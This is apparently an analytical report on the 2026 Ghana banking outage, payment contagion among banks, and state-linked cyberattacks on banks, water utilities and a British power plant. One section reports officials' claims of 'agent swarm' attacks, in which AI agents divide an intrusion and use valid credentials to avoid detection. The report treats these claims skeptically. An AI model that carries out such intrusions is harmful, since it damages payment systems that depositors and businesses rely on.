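The Ghana Interbank Payment and Settlement Systems, or GhIPSS, is a central bank subsidiary that clears payments between banks. Some early media reports mentioned scheduled maintenance at GhIPSS, and others mentioned a possible breach. No official has confirmed a breach, and GhIPSS cut at least some of the links itself. Ghanaian Times' *6 arrested in connection with cyberattack* (2026) reports the minister as saying that GhIPSS followed its protocols and suspended all online banking services to contain the attack. The Cyber Security Authority, the government agency that protects critical systems, also told banks to suspend their online platforms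 while specialists worked on them.

But GhIPSS suspended services on Monday 30 November, and transfers had already been failing on the Friday. The attackers may have disabled something, or banks may have disconnected as a precaution without telling their customers why. The minister's assurances do not settle the matter either. The New Statesman's *Six persons of interest arrested over Ghana banking cyberattacks* (2026) reports that he denied the central bank had ever been compromised but said only that GhIPSS and the banking systems "remain active", which can be true of a system with an intruder inside it.

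On 5 December a Cyber Security Authority spokesman said that the attack had been aimed at payment service providers, not individual depositors (Mensah, 2026, *Cyberattacks*). These companies offer electronic payments and often connect to the banking system through a sponsoring bank. A fraud consultant had already said that the attackers hit a payment platform, though the central bank had not confirmed this when *Ghana Hack Hit Payment Platform, Expert Says* (Diarra, 2026) reported it. The minister had also ordered banks to guard against requests arriving through providers and their sponsors. If attackers were sending payment requests that looked genuine, cutting the shared links would have been a quick way to stop them.

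The task force may find it hard to settle the question convincingly. allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026) lists GhIPSS and the central bank among the task force's members, so both are helping to investigate a failure for which they may be partly responsible. Kojo Oppong Nkrumah, an opposition lawmaker, has called for a separate parliamentary inquiry.

If GhIPSS and the banks cut most of the links themselves, they caused much of the outage. Cyberattacks are usually judged by their scale and effects, which is harder to do in this case. The resulting harm still matters, because an attacker who breaks into a payment company can expect the authorities to disconnect it. But the authorities decide how many services to suspend and for how long, so the size of such an outage is weak evidence of what the attacker intended.

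### "Agent swarm"

At a bankers' dinner on 28 November, the central bank's governor, Johnson Asiama, blamed "agent swarm cyber-attacks that have intensified this week". An AI agent is a program that can carry out a task over many steps, and a swarm is several agents working together on one operation. GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026) explains that each agent can handle a different part of an intrusion while they exchange information. They can also use valid passwords and ordinary administrative tools, which makes them harder to detect.

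That is how such an attack could work in general, and officials have not published technical evidence that it happened in Ghana. The minister told parliament on 1 December that the attacks were "coordinated and AI powered", according to Mensah's *Cyberattacks have not shut down Ghana’s banking system* (2026). But The New Statesman's *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026) reports that the central bank had not confirmed the use of AI, despite the governor's remark. After the attack on Poland, by contrast, CERT Polska identified oddities in one wiper's code that suggested a language model had written it.

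AI agents are a plausible explanation, because they can now carry out much of an intrusion. However, ordinary automated tools can also attack several banks at once, and a weakness at one shared provider could make all its partner banks fail together. Officials also have a reason to emphasise AI, since a novel and sophisticated attack makes them look less negligent. One member of parliament has already accused staff at GhIPSS and other agencies of having "slept on their jobs".

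### Governing without a named attacker

On 1 December the minister told parliament that the government knew who had carried out the attacks, and how, when and where, but did not name anyone. Two days later the minister announced that security agencies had arrested six "persons of interest" in the previous 48 hours. The government had not published their names by then, according to The Rio Times' *Ghana Arrests Six Over Bank Cyberattacks* (2026). On 5 December the Cyber Security Authority was still questioning them and said its account of the target was what it knew "now". The arrests make ordinary crime the most likely explanation, but the suspects could be innocent or have worked for someone else.

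The government had to act before it had any of this information. Keeping the links open might have let the attackers continue, but closing them delayed wages and payments to suppliers. The government also had to reassure depositors, because frightened customers can drain a bank of cash even when its computers are working. The central bank did this within days, before investigators could have known the full extent of the damage. Lower transaction limits helped by slowing theft and panic withdrawals, although they could also make customers more suspicious.

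The reassurance left room for doubt. Habib Iddrisu, an opposition lawmaker, told parliament on 3 December that many people had lost money and some had still not received their salaries. The agencies did not respond when Greig asked whether the attackers had stolen funds. The minister had announced a free phone line for complaints, but Iddrisu and then the speaker of parliament called it from the chamber and heard a recording that the number was incorrect. The minister and another lawmaker had been able to get through.

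Ghana was not in a military crisis, so the government could treat the attack as a police matter. A country that expected an attack from a neighbour would have found that harder. On the day transfers failed in Ghana, customers of two British banks also had trouble with digital services, and Reuters reported a breach of a US Air Force computing platform. There is no evidence of a connection, but an anxious government could easily see a pattern and blame the rival it already feared. The minister could also have caused alarm by saying that further "kinetic action" was under way. He apparently meant arrests, but armed forces use the phrase for physical force.

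### How one bank's failure drains the others

Payment delays can spread because a bank usually keeps much less in its central bank account than it pays out in a day, and relies on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. If hackers stop a large bank from sending payments, they cause more disruption if the bank can still receive them.

Suppose three banks have accounts at the central bank. A has 30 million in its account, and B and C have 10 million each. During the day, A has to pay B 30 million, then B has to pay C 35 million, and then C has to pay A 40 million. The table shows what happens on a normal day and on a day when A can receive money but not send it. Amounts are in millions, and a bank that cannot pay in full pays what it has.

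| Bank | Cash at start | Owes | Cash at end, normal day | Pays when A is disabled | Cash at end when A is disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 to B | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 35 to C | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 40 to A | 5 | 20 | 0 |

On a normal day, 50 million in cash supports 105 million in payments. When A cannot send, B can pay C only 10 million, and C can then pay A only 20 million. This leaves A holding all the cash and unable to use it. In total, 75 million in payments fail, of which only 30 million were due from A.

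If C hears about the attack and stops paying A out of fear, C keeps 20 million, but the day's completed payments fall from 30 million to 10 million. A central bank can keep payments moving by lending B the missing 25 million. B can then pay C in full, and C can pay A in full, leaving only A's payment to B missing. When A recovers and pays B, B can repay the loan.

Cutting every link, as GhIPSS did with online banking, would stop all 105 million in payments but leave each bank with the cash it started with. A complete suspension is therefore worse for customers in the short run, but it prevents healthy banks from losing their cash to a disabled one. No Ghanaian official has reported that a bank ran out of cash.

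The best-known study of this process is *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), by Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The economists used confidential data on real payment days in 2018 from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks. They simulated an attack that stopped one of the five most active banks from sending payments for a full day while it still received them. They then recalculated every other bank's end-of-day balance and counted a bank as impaired if its balance fell far below its usual level.

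On average, an attack on one of the five impaired 38 percent of the network, measured by the assets of the other banks. In a further simulation, banks reacted to the uncertainty by holding on to their cash, and the payments they failed to make reached more than 2.5 times the country's daily economic output. The study also found that many small banks failing at once could do serious damage. This could happen if they all relied on the same technology company, a shared weakness much like the one Ghanaian officials describe.

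The 38 percent figure measures how far a shock could spread if nobody intervened, not how much of the banking system would collapse. An impaired bank might still have enough money to make its payments, and the Federal Reserve could lend to one that did not. The main simulation leaves out such loans and assumes that other banks keep paying the disabled one all day, though they might stop within hours. It is therefore a poor forecast of what would happen in a country with an alert central bank.

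### The ICBC attack

A real attack in November 2023 showed how such a rescue can work. Ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, disabled systems at the American brokerage unit of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC). The unit settled trades in US government bonds for other firms. It lost its electronic connection to BNY Mellon, the bank that handles most settlement in that market. Bloomberg reported that a messenger had to carry trade details across Manhattan on a USB stick.

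Reuters reported that the unit temporarily owed BNY Mellon $9 billion, far more than its own capital, and that its Chinese parent supplied money to cover the debt. ICBC said it had cleared the bond trades made on the day of the attack and the short-term loans arranged the next day. Some trades went to other firms or settled late, but the market kept working.

BNY Mellon and the parent company helped the brokerage in the same way that the central bank's loan helps B in the example. The attack is therefore better evidence that lenders can contain a payment failure than that one disabled firm can bring down a market. A smaller firm without a rich parent might have left its partners with losses, and an attack on BNY Mellon itself would have been much harder to work around.

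ICBC belongs largely to the Chinese state, and the attack took place in the United States, so it could have caused a diplomatic dispute. But LockBit, a criminal ransomware gang, said it was responsible, and its representative told Reuters that ICBC had paid a ransom. The gang's motive was financial, and neither government had reason to suspect the other. Ghana had no such public explanation in the first days of its outage.

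### Why false records are harder to repair

Both cases were mainly interruptions. Banks knew that payments had stopped and could restart them once the systems were safe. If an attacker alters records instead, payments continue and the damage can grow before anyone notices.

Suppose A's computers keep working but hackers send C 10 million of the 30 million meant for B. B then has only 30 million when it needs to pay C 35 million. C's customers may withdraw the extra 10 million or send it elsewhere before anyone finds the error. A central bank can lend to B, but it cannot tell from the balances alone how much B is owed. Settlement is also meant to be final, so the banks usually have to correct a wrong payment with a new one in the opposite direction, and the recipient may no longer have the money.

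American banks set up Sheltered Harbor in 2015, a scheme whose members store protected copies of customer account data every night. A bank that loses its systems can use the latest copy to give customers access to their money. But after weeks of tampering, the bank would have to find an older copy it could trust and rebuild the record of every genuine payment made since.

This difference affects the risk of escalation as well as the repair. After an interruption, a government can restore service first and identify the culprit later. But doubt about who owns what could make depositors and foreign banks withdraw even after systems are running again, so leaders would be under pressure to respond before they had reliable evidence.

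### What people can use when payments stop

Under international standards issued in 2012 by central banks and securities regulators, important payment and settlement systems should plan to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption and to complete settlement by the end of the day, even in extreme circumstances. These goals suit a fire or a power cut, when staff can move work to a second data centre. But after a cyberattack, that centre may contain the same malicious software or false data. Under guidance published in 2016, operators should therefore still aim for two hours, but should not resume if doing so would increase the danger. Some Ghanaian banks were offline for days, partly because the authorities wanted them to be secure before they reconnected.

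Customers need another way to pay in the meantime, and few countries have a good electronic one. *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (Tronco, 2026) describes a survey of 25 central banks, published on 1 December 2026 by OMFIF, a central banking research group, and the technology company Giesecke+Devrient. More than 70 percent thought financial stability would be in critical or significant danger if the biggest payment provider in their country failed for a whole day. However, 92 percent said their country had no offline way to pay, or only limited or proprietary ones, and 71 percent named offline payments among the areas most in need of public intervention.

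The survey is small, and Giesecke+Devrient sells offline payment technology, so the company benefits from the conclusion that governments should invest in that technology. Alternatives are still lacking, however. Tronco cites Federal Reserve staff who in 2024 found no evidence of a fully offline digital payment system in regular use. Some products sold as offline can record a purchase without a connection but need one later for clearing and settlement. A seller who accepts such a payment risks a loss if the buyer has already spent the same money elsewhere. A limit on each payment can keep that loss small but makes the system less useful for wages or rent.

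Cash is still the most practical fallback. When ransomware hit BridgePay, an American payment processor, in February 2026, some shops and local governments accepted only cash. Ghana could also rely on cash, which many people there still use for about half of their transactions, and on mobile wallets that kept working. But cash runs out if banks cannot refill their ATMs, and it is little help to a company that has to pay hundreds of workers in different towns. A country that has nearly abandoned cash would have less time to find out who had attacked it before the disruption became a political emergency.

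## Attacks on banks between Iran, Israel and the United States, 2011 to 2026

Iran, Israel and the United States have hacked one another for years, so each has an obvious suspect when a bank goes offline, unlike Ghana when its payments failed. Iranian hackers blocked American banks' websites between 2011 and 2013. In June 2025, during a war, hackers who were probably working with Israel destroyed bank data and cryptocurrency in Iran. A year later, unidentified attackers disrupted systems that Iran's largest banks share. The later attacks did far more damage than the first, but the wider conflict had also become far more violent.

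### Traffic floods against American banks

In the first campaign, hackers used distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which they took over thousands of computers around the world and made them all send traffic to a bank's website at once, keeping customers out. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians*, published in March 2016, the attacks began in about December 2011 and came almost every week from September 2012 to about May 2013, during American business hours. They hit 46 companies, most of them in finance, on more than 176 days.

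The traffic peaked at 140 gigabits a second, when most large banks had equipped their websites to handle no more than 40. Hundreds of thousands of customers could not reach their accounts online, but the hackers stole no customer data. The banks spent tens of millions of dollars keeping their sites running. Divided among 46 companies, that averages little more than $2 million each at most, which a large bank can easily afford.

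A group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed the September 2012 attacks on American banks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Denial of service attacks against U.S. banks in 2012–2013*. American intelligence officials believed that the Iranian government was responsible. Press reports at the time described the attacks as a response to American sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. In an April 2013 memo published by The Intercept (2015), the National Security Agency (NSA) called them retaliation for Western activities against Iran's "nuclear sector". That phrase could cover both sanctions and Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment and that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel. If Stuxnet was part of the motive, Iran responded to a cyberattack on a nuclear site with cyberattacks on commercial banks.

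### Why Washington held back

According to The Washington Post's *U.S. rallied 120 nations in response to 2012 cyberattack on American banks* (2014), the Obama administration considered several stronger responses. Officials dismissed hacking into the attackers' network in Iran as too provocative. Keith Alexander, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command, proposed shutting down only the attack software on the hijacked servers. Other officials doubted that the shutdown could be so precise, and feared that interfering with a server in Iran would violate Iranian sovereignty. The administration even decided against a private diplomatic protest because Iran might step up the attacks in response.

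Instead, in autumn 2012, the United States asked 120 countries to block the traffic and clean up the hijacked servers on their territory. The traffic eased but did not stop. Iran scaled back the campaign in spring 2013, during nuclear talks and shortly before its presidential election. James Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, attributed the reduction to progress in the talks and the prospect of changes to the sanctions.

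The United States did not use force mainly because the attacks did too little harm. In April 2013 a military official said the disruption was "not even close" to justifying a military response, cyber or otherwise, The Japan Times (2013) reported. The official did wonder what would happen if the public began to lose confidence in the banks. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, also warned that the United States might blame the wrong attacker. The administration did not want to say publicly how much damage would trigger a response, since a stated threshold might oblige it to act.

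The indictments came almost three years after the attacks on the banks ended, so they were not an alternative to force during the attacks. Prosecutors charged seven employees of two Iranian companies that they said worked for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military organisation. One had allegedly received credit towards compulsory military service for the work. Prosecutors also accused another of repeatedly entering the control system of a small dam in Rye, New York. The intruder could have operated the dam's gate remotely if staff had not disconnected it for maintenance.

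James Comey, the FBI director, predicted that naming the hackers would "change behavior", but there is little sign that it did. Iran's foreign ministry complained that the United States had offered no documentary evidence, according to The Iran Primer's *US Indicts Iranians Suspected of Cyberattacks*. Bank Director's *Prosecuting a Cyberattack* notes that all seven hackers were still in Iran more than five years after the attacks began. After the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, a financial industry group reported a sharp rise in denial-of-service attacks on the sector, according to American Banker's *War in Iran brings cyber frontline to U.S. banks*. Still, criminal charges let the United States accuse Iran in detail without demanding anything Iran would have to refuse in public.

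The campaign shows that a powerful country will tolerate months of disruption if the harm stays small. It is less useful for predicting how the United States would respond to serious damage. One former official told the Post that the hackers could have brought the banks' networks down by concentrating everything they had on a few targets.

### Bank Sepah and Nobitex, June 2025

The second episode took place during the war between Israel and Iran. The war lasted from 13 to 24 June 2025, and American aircraft joined the bombing before the ceasefire (Khorrami, 2025, *Digital frontlines*). On 17 June, a group called Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed the data of Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank that pays Iran's armed forces.

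The best account of the damage is from Hamidreza Amouzegar, a senior engineer at Dotin, which supplies software to Iranian banks. Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025) quotes him describing how Sepah's main data centre went dark and all its stored data appeared to be corrupted. Engineers switched to the backup site and found the same damage. The attackers also hit Bank Pasargad, which Predatory Sparrow did not mention.

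Dotin had built a data centre that fits in a suitcase and can run card payments for a short time. Pasargad already had one and restored limited services early on 19 June. Sepah did not, and its cards worked again only on 20 June, after engineers rebuilt the system from partial copies kept offline. Without those copies, the bank might have had no reliable record of what it owed its customers.

Amouzegar dates Sepah's full recovery to 27 June, which is probably too early. Iran International's *Banking disruptions persist in Iran after cyberattacks target major banks* (2025) reported on 29 June that online banking and cash machines at both banks were still mostly out of order. Dotin also had a commercial reason to make the recovery look quick.

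Amouzegar estimated that losing one day meant losing more than 30 million transactions. The Wall Street Journal reported in *How Israel-Aligned Hackers Hobbled Iran’s Financial System* (2025) that military retirees did not receive their pay. The outage may also have affected petrol stations that process payments through Sepah, according to The Record's *Pro-Israel hackers claim breach of Iranian bank amid military escalation*.

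The next day Predatory Sparrow attacked Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, where 11 million customers trade rials for digital currencies. The exchange put its loss at about $100 million, and outside estimates ranged from $81 million to more than $90 million. The hackers sent the money to addresses that contained insults to the Revolutionary Guards instead of keeping it, and those addresses are the evidence that it is gone.

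A cryptocurrency address is a string of characters calculated from a secret key, and only someone with the key can spend what the address holds. Nobody can work backwards from an address to its key, so the only way to get a chosen phrase into a usable address is to generate keys at random until one produces it. In a common format with 58 possible characters, each additional character in the phrase multiplies the expected number of attempts by 58. One of the insults had 18 characters, so it would take about 5 × 10³¹ attempts. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need more than a trillion years. The hackers must have made up the addresses without having any keys. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, concluded for this reason that the hackers had destroyed the money as a political message.

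Nobitex promised to restore its customers' balances in full, which would shift the loss to the company. It was still offline when the Journal published its report at the end of June.

### The link to Israel

The case for Israeli involvement is circumstantial. O'Neill and Shahla (2025), in *Iran-Israel Conflict Spreads to Hacks on Banks, Crypto*, trace Predatory Sparrow's record to 2021, when it claimed to have destroyed data at Iran's national railway. It later disabled payment systems at petrol stations and made a steel mill spill molten metal. Few independent activists could manage attacks like these, and the group's targets match Israel's interests. Many private security experts therefore suspect that it has links to the Israeli government. Technical evidence is unusually scarce because the group tends to destroy the traces of its attacks.

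Israel's foreign ministry did not answer O'Neill and Shahla's request for comment. Officials at the country's bureau against terrorist financing told the Journal they had no information about a link between Israel and the group, but said Israel was broadly targeting the economic infrastructure that pays for Iran's military. Amir Rad, the head of Nobitex, said an initial investigation suggested Israeli government support, but declined to provide proof. Israel was probably behind the group, although no public evidence shows who gave the orders.

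The attacks are little evidence of how a war might start, since Israel had been bombing Iran for four days when Sepah's computers failed. John Hultquist of Google thought that most disruptive hacks aimed more at influence than at practical effect, and he had earlier seen a psychological purpose in Sandworm's 2022 attack on Ukraine's grid. Predatory Sparrow tried to cause panic by urging Iranians to withdraw their money "before it is too late". Groups that support Iran responded by flooding Israeli government websites with traffic and trying to trick Israelis into giving access to their phones. Israel's cyber directorate said that Iranian cyberattacks had caused no damage in the preceding weeks. Iran responded to Israel mainly with missiles, which it had already been firing before the attack on the bank.

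### The shared systems of Iran's banks, June 2026

A larger war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and Gulf states. General Caine said American cyber and space operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors, according to CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*. Unit 42, a team of security researchers, reported that Iran was almost entirely cut off from the internet for 47 days, until the government began restoring access on 17 April.

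By June 2026 the large-scale fighting seems to have paused, though relations remained hostile. *Iran's Banking Sector Under Sustained Cyber Pressure*, published by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, refers to "ongoing regional tensions" and to the harm that cyberattacks can do without direct military confrontation. The bank attacks that month are therefore more relevant to the early steps of a conflict than those of 2025, even though a major war had begun only months before the June attacks.

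On 13 June 2026, electronic payments stopped working in supermarkets, restaurants and petrol stations in Tehran. Some businesses wrote down purchases by hand to collect the money later, according to the Oman Observer's *Cyberattack disrupts banking services in Iran* (2026). The disruption affected four state-linked banks: Melli, Tejarat, Saderat and the Export Development Bank. The banks' coordination council blamed a "limited cyberattack" and said that evening that services were back to normal.

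The next day, officials said that cards worked again at Tejarat and Saderat but that repairs continued at the other two banks, according to Xinhua's *"Limited" cyberattack disrupts 4 Iranian banks' services, no data leakage reported* (2026). On 19 June, IntelliNews' *Iran's four major banks face sixth day of service hacks* (2026) reported that online banking and transfers between cards were still widely unavailable at all four. The council apologised, and newer notices blamed "technical disruptions to processing infrastructure" and no longer mentioned a cyberattack.

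A second attack, on 23 June, hit the card systems of Melli, Saderat and Tejarat, and officials again called it a cyberattack. The Informatics Services Corporation, which runs much of the banks' shared technology, suspended all card operations at the three banks to stop the intruders from getting further, as Reuters reported in Dawn's *Iran says card-based banking hit by cyberattack on three lenders* (2026). Two days later, Cyber Daily's *Islamic Republic confirms banking infrastructure cyber incident* (2026) reported that Iran's Cyber Command had confirmed an attack without naming the attacker. Customers of at least six more banks reported problems in the following days.

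Meisam Zohourian, a member of parliament's economic commission, said on 2 July that another attack had briefly disrupted services between banks. Iran International's *Iran MP says new cyberattack hit banking network* (2026) quotes him as saying that a foreign state might have backed it. By 6 July the central bank said there were no new problems and the main interbank systems were working normally, according to IntelliNews' *Iran central bank says no new disruption after banking cyberattack* (2026).

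The Informatics Services Corporation was central to these events. The central bank owns part of it, and NIAC notes that it operates both the national bank card network and the electronic payment system. An attacker who gets into its systems can disrupt many banks without breaking into each one. According to Iran Daily's *Cyberattack-hit services at four Iranian banks being restored*, the corporation said after the first attack that its own protective measures had affected some services, as later happened in Ghana. Other banks also had problems because people who could not use their usual bank turned to those that still worked and overloaded them.

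### Attack, fault or government policy

On Telegram, a group called Black Wolves claimed responsibility for the first attack and wrote that "a silent war is unfolding". The Oman Observer calls it an Iranian hacker group. Iranian authorities have not confirmed the claim, and nobody has published evidence that connects the group to a state. It could be a group of Iranian dissidents, a cover for a foreign government or people taking credit for someone else's attack.

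Some analysts in Iran suspected that their own government was quietly limiting access to accounts so that people could not move their savings into gold and foreign currency. This theory might explain why transfers stayed down for days, but it does not explain well why payment terminals in petrol stations failed, and no document supports it.

The most likely explanation is a real attack followed by a slow, difficult repair. If so, officials may have been partly honest when they changed "cyberattack" to "technical disruptions", because by the sixth day the problem may well have been damaged equipment rather than an active intruder. Zohourian said replacing hardware had not fully solved it. But officials had promised quick fixes that did not happen, and the new wording let them avoid saying how badly the attackers had damaged the corporation's systems.

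### Denial by the victim

Victims, like attackers, can have reasons to deny a cyberattack. The Jerusalem Post reports that earlier in 2026 Iran's central bank insisted that services at Sepah and Melli banks were running "as usual". Iran International describes a familiar pattern in which payments fail, officials ask for patience, and services return without a full explanation.

Denial by both sides could make retaliation less likely. If a government says that a machine broke, or that it does not know who broke it, the public has no enemy to demand revenge against. Iran's behaviour fits this idea to some extent. In June 2025 Iranian media and military sources blamed Israel within two days of the attack on Sepah, according to Report (2025), an Azerbaijani news agency. The two countries were already at war, so the accusation did not commit Iran to anything new. In June 2026, when a public accusation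 could have created pressure to resume the fighting, Iranian officials named no country.

Other explanations fit just as well. Investigators may not have known who was responsible. Zohourian said in July that nobody had yet identified the cause for certain. A government that fears a run on its banks also has reason to play down an attack, whether or not it plans to respond.

Denying an attack works badly when the attackers want publicity. Predatory Sparrow and Black Wolves announced their attacks online, and millions of customers could see that their cards did not work. A government that blames a fault may then be accused of incompetence, or of secretly restricting access to people's money. The attacker may also strike again if it takes silence to mean it won't be punished. The two main attacks of June 2026 were ten days apart, though nothing shows that Iran's response to the first encouraged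 the second.

Denial is also aimed mostly at the public. Military and intelligence officials may know or suspect who carried out an attack, and they can retaliate in secret. In late July, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran was probably behind a cyberattack on more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). No public evidence connects that attack to the bank attacks, but a government can keep quiet about one attack while preparing another. Denial probably gives leaders more time and more choice about how to respond, but they still have reasons to respond.

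### The 2003 decision and the proposed ban

States have sometimes chosen not to attack banks when they could have. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies planned a cyberattack to freeze billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's accounts and cripple his government's finances. Markoff and Shanker (2009), in *Halted ’03 Iraq Plan Illustrates U.S. Fear of Cyberwar Risk*, quote a senior official who was sure the attack would have worked. The Bush administration never approved it, because officials feared the damage would spread through the Middle East to Europe and perhaps to the United States.

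The United States held back out of self-interest. It invaded Iraq anyway, so it was not trying to avoid escalation, and the account contains no evidence that officials thought banks deserved special protection.

In *Towards a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*, Maurer, Levite and Perkovich (2017) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposed turning such caution into a rule. The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, would promise not to deliberately tamper with the "integrity" of financial institutions' data and algorithms, or knowingly help others do so. Each government would also help others stop such attacks when they came from its territory. This would reduce the need to prove who was responsible, because a victim could ask for help without accusing anyone.

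The ban would apply in war as well as in peace. Maurer and colleagues argue that existing law gives financial data little clear protection once a war begins. The 2013 edition of the *Tallinn Manual* did not treat data as an object that the laws of war protect. The United States also considers assets that sustain a war effort legitimate targets, which could include a bank that pays soldiers. Maurer and colleagues also argue that countries need working banks to rebuild after a war and to pay any reparations.

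In *Toward a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*, Maurer, Levite and Perkovich (2017) left attacks that only interrupt a service out of their proposed norm, because false data is harder to repair and can spread distrust across borders. In a two-page summary, they suggested that the G20 study whether to include interruptions later.

The ban would therefore not have covered the traffic floods of 2011 to 2013. It would not have covered the outages of June 2026 either, if Iranian officials are right that the attackers did not get into customer data. In the Sepah attack, the attackers apparently erased or corrupted the bank's records. American law on government computers treats the destruction of data as a loss of integrity, so the attack would have broken the proposed rule under that definition, but not under a narrower reading that covers only secretly falsified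 records.

The Nobitex attack fits the proposal even less well. The hackers used genuine keys, so the public ledgers correctly show where the money went, but about $100 million is permanently inaccessible. A rule meant to protect confidence in the financial system would seem incomplete if it allowed that.

No state is known to have secretly changed bank balances in any of the three episodes. This is only weak evidence of a norm against doing so, because secret changes would be useless to a group that wants publicity, and a victim might not have noticed them yet.

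Fear of spillover protected Iraqi banks in 2003, but it protects Iran's banks much less. Sanctions have largely cut them off from the international system, so an attacker can wreck one with little risk to its own economy. Maurer and colleagues recognised that states with few ties to the global economy might not respect the ban, but those states' banks are also the safest for others to attack. In *Predatory Sparrow Hacks Iran’s Financial System*, Doran and Riboua regard the 2025 attacks as an Israeli success that offers Washington "new tools" against Iran. If other governments reached the same conclusion, American banks would have much more to lose than Iranian ones.

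## The 2026 attacks on American water systems and a British power plant

In late July 2026, about five months into the war between the United States and Iran, hackers attacked control equipment at water utilities in at least 12 American states. The same month, according to The Telegraph, hackers linked to Iran shut down a small British power plant for four days. Neither the American nor the British government has formally blamed Iran. The water attacks matter for power grids because power plants use the same kinds of controller, and because the attacks tested how a government responds to sabotage at home while it fights a war abroad.

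### Pumps, towers and boil-water notices

The first reports came from Minnesota, where hackers struck on 26 and 27 July. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes what happened in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people. On Monday morning an operator found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. The city asked residents to save water and drew on a storage tank, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually.

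Most of the affected towns had less trouble. Plymouth had communication problems at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations but kept operating by hand, according to The Hacker News (2026). South St. Paul and Maple Plain also kept their services running, although Maple Plain declared a state of emergency. State officials counted more than 30 "impacted" systems, but the term meant only that investigators had confirmed malicious activity there, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

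The most damaging attack was in Clayton County, near Atlanta, where hackers locked out the operators and shut down a pump station. Water pressure fell, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The county therefore told customers to boil their water, then lifted the notice after testing, according to The Record's *Cyberattacks on water systems expand to 12 states*. Utilities elsewhere reported flooding to the FBI.

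SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* attributes the attack's mild outcome to operators' quick response, manual controls and the water stored in towers. A power company would not have had a similar reserve, because grids store so little energy.

Water service returned before normal operations did. In a 30 July alert, CISA (2026) mentioned "sustained manual operations", but federal agencies have not said how long these lasted.

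### How many systems the hackers reached

CSIS counted 55 publicly reported attacks in nine states. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) lists 36 in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one each in Alabama, South Dakota, Oregon, Arkansas and Utah. CSIS rated the Clayton County attack medium in severity and all the others lower.

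CISA published a higher figure in August. The agency saw malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in July, but no significant disruption. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* treats these as 100 utilities, though one utility can own several such systems. The United States has more than 150,000 water systems, so the attacks reached less than 0.1 percent of them. Still, Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once, and that he knew of victims outside the water sector.

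### One weakness in many towns

The hackers attacked programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that operate equipment such as pumps and valves. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, reports attacks on only two models, both made by Rockwell Automation. The hackers reached the controllers over the internet and changed passwords and network settings, so staff could no longer monitor or control the equipment. At least one organisation also found changes to its controllers' programs.

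Many of the controllers were connected to the internet through a cellular modem with no firewall. CISA later found that in some cases the hackers disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, which could have let a dangerous fault develop unnoticed (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*).

Outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so a method that worked in one town could work in others. Poland's wind and solar farms had the same weakness. A shared contractor might also explain why Minnesota suffered most. This seems simpler than the explanation in Small Wars Journal, which suggests that the attackers chose the state for political reasons, because it was prominent in that year's elections and President Trump often attacked its Democratic government. Investigators could test the contractor explanation by comparing who installed the equipment at each site.

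### What is known about the British plant

The Telegraph broke the British story on 22 August, and most other coverage relies on its report. The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* sets out what the newspaper reported and what the government confirmed. The Telegraph reported the four-day shutdown and the link to Iran. The government confirmed an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" and said there was never a risk to the wider energy system. It has not named the plant, explained how the hackers got in or formally blamed anyone.

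The Financial Times described the site as a peaker plant, which runs for short periods when demand is high or the wind drops. Many of Britain's peaker plants run for only a few hours a week, so this one may have lost very little output in its four days offline. It is unclear whether the hackers kept it shut for four days or the owner left it off while checking the equipment. Nobody lost power, according to The Record's *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*.

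The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had apparently received no reports of outages from regulated power stations. This is consistent with The Telegraph's report, in which a government source said the plant was too small to have a legal duty to report cyberattacks. Britain could therefore miss a series of attacks on small plants. In a LinkedIn post quoted in SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days*, Phil Tonkin of Dragos wrote that the loss of one such plant can be managed well, but that hackers can often repeat these attacks and could do so on a larger scale.

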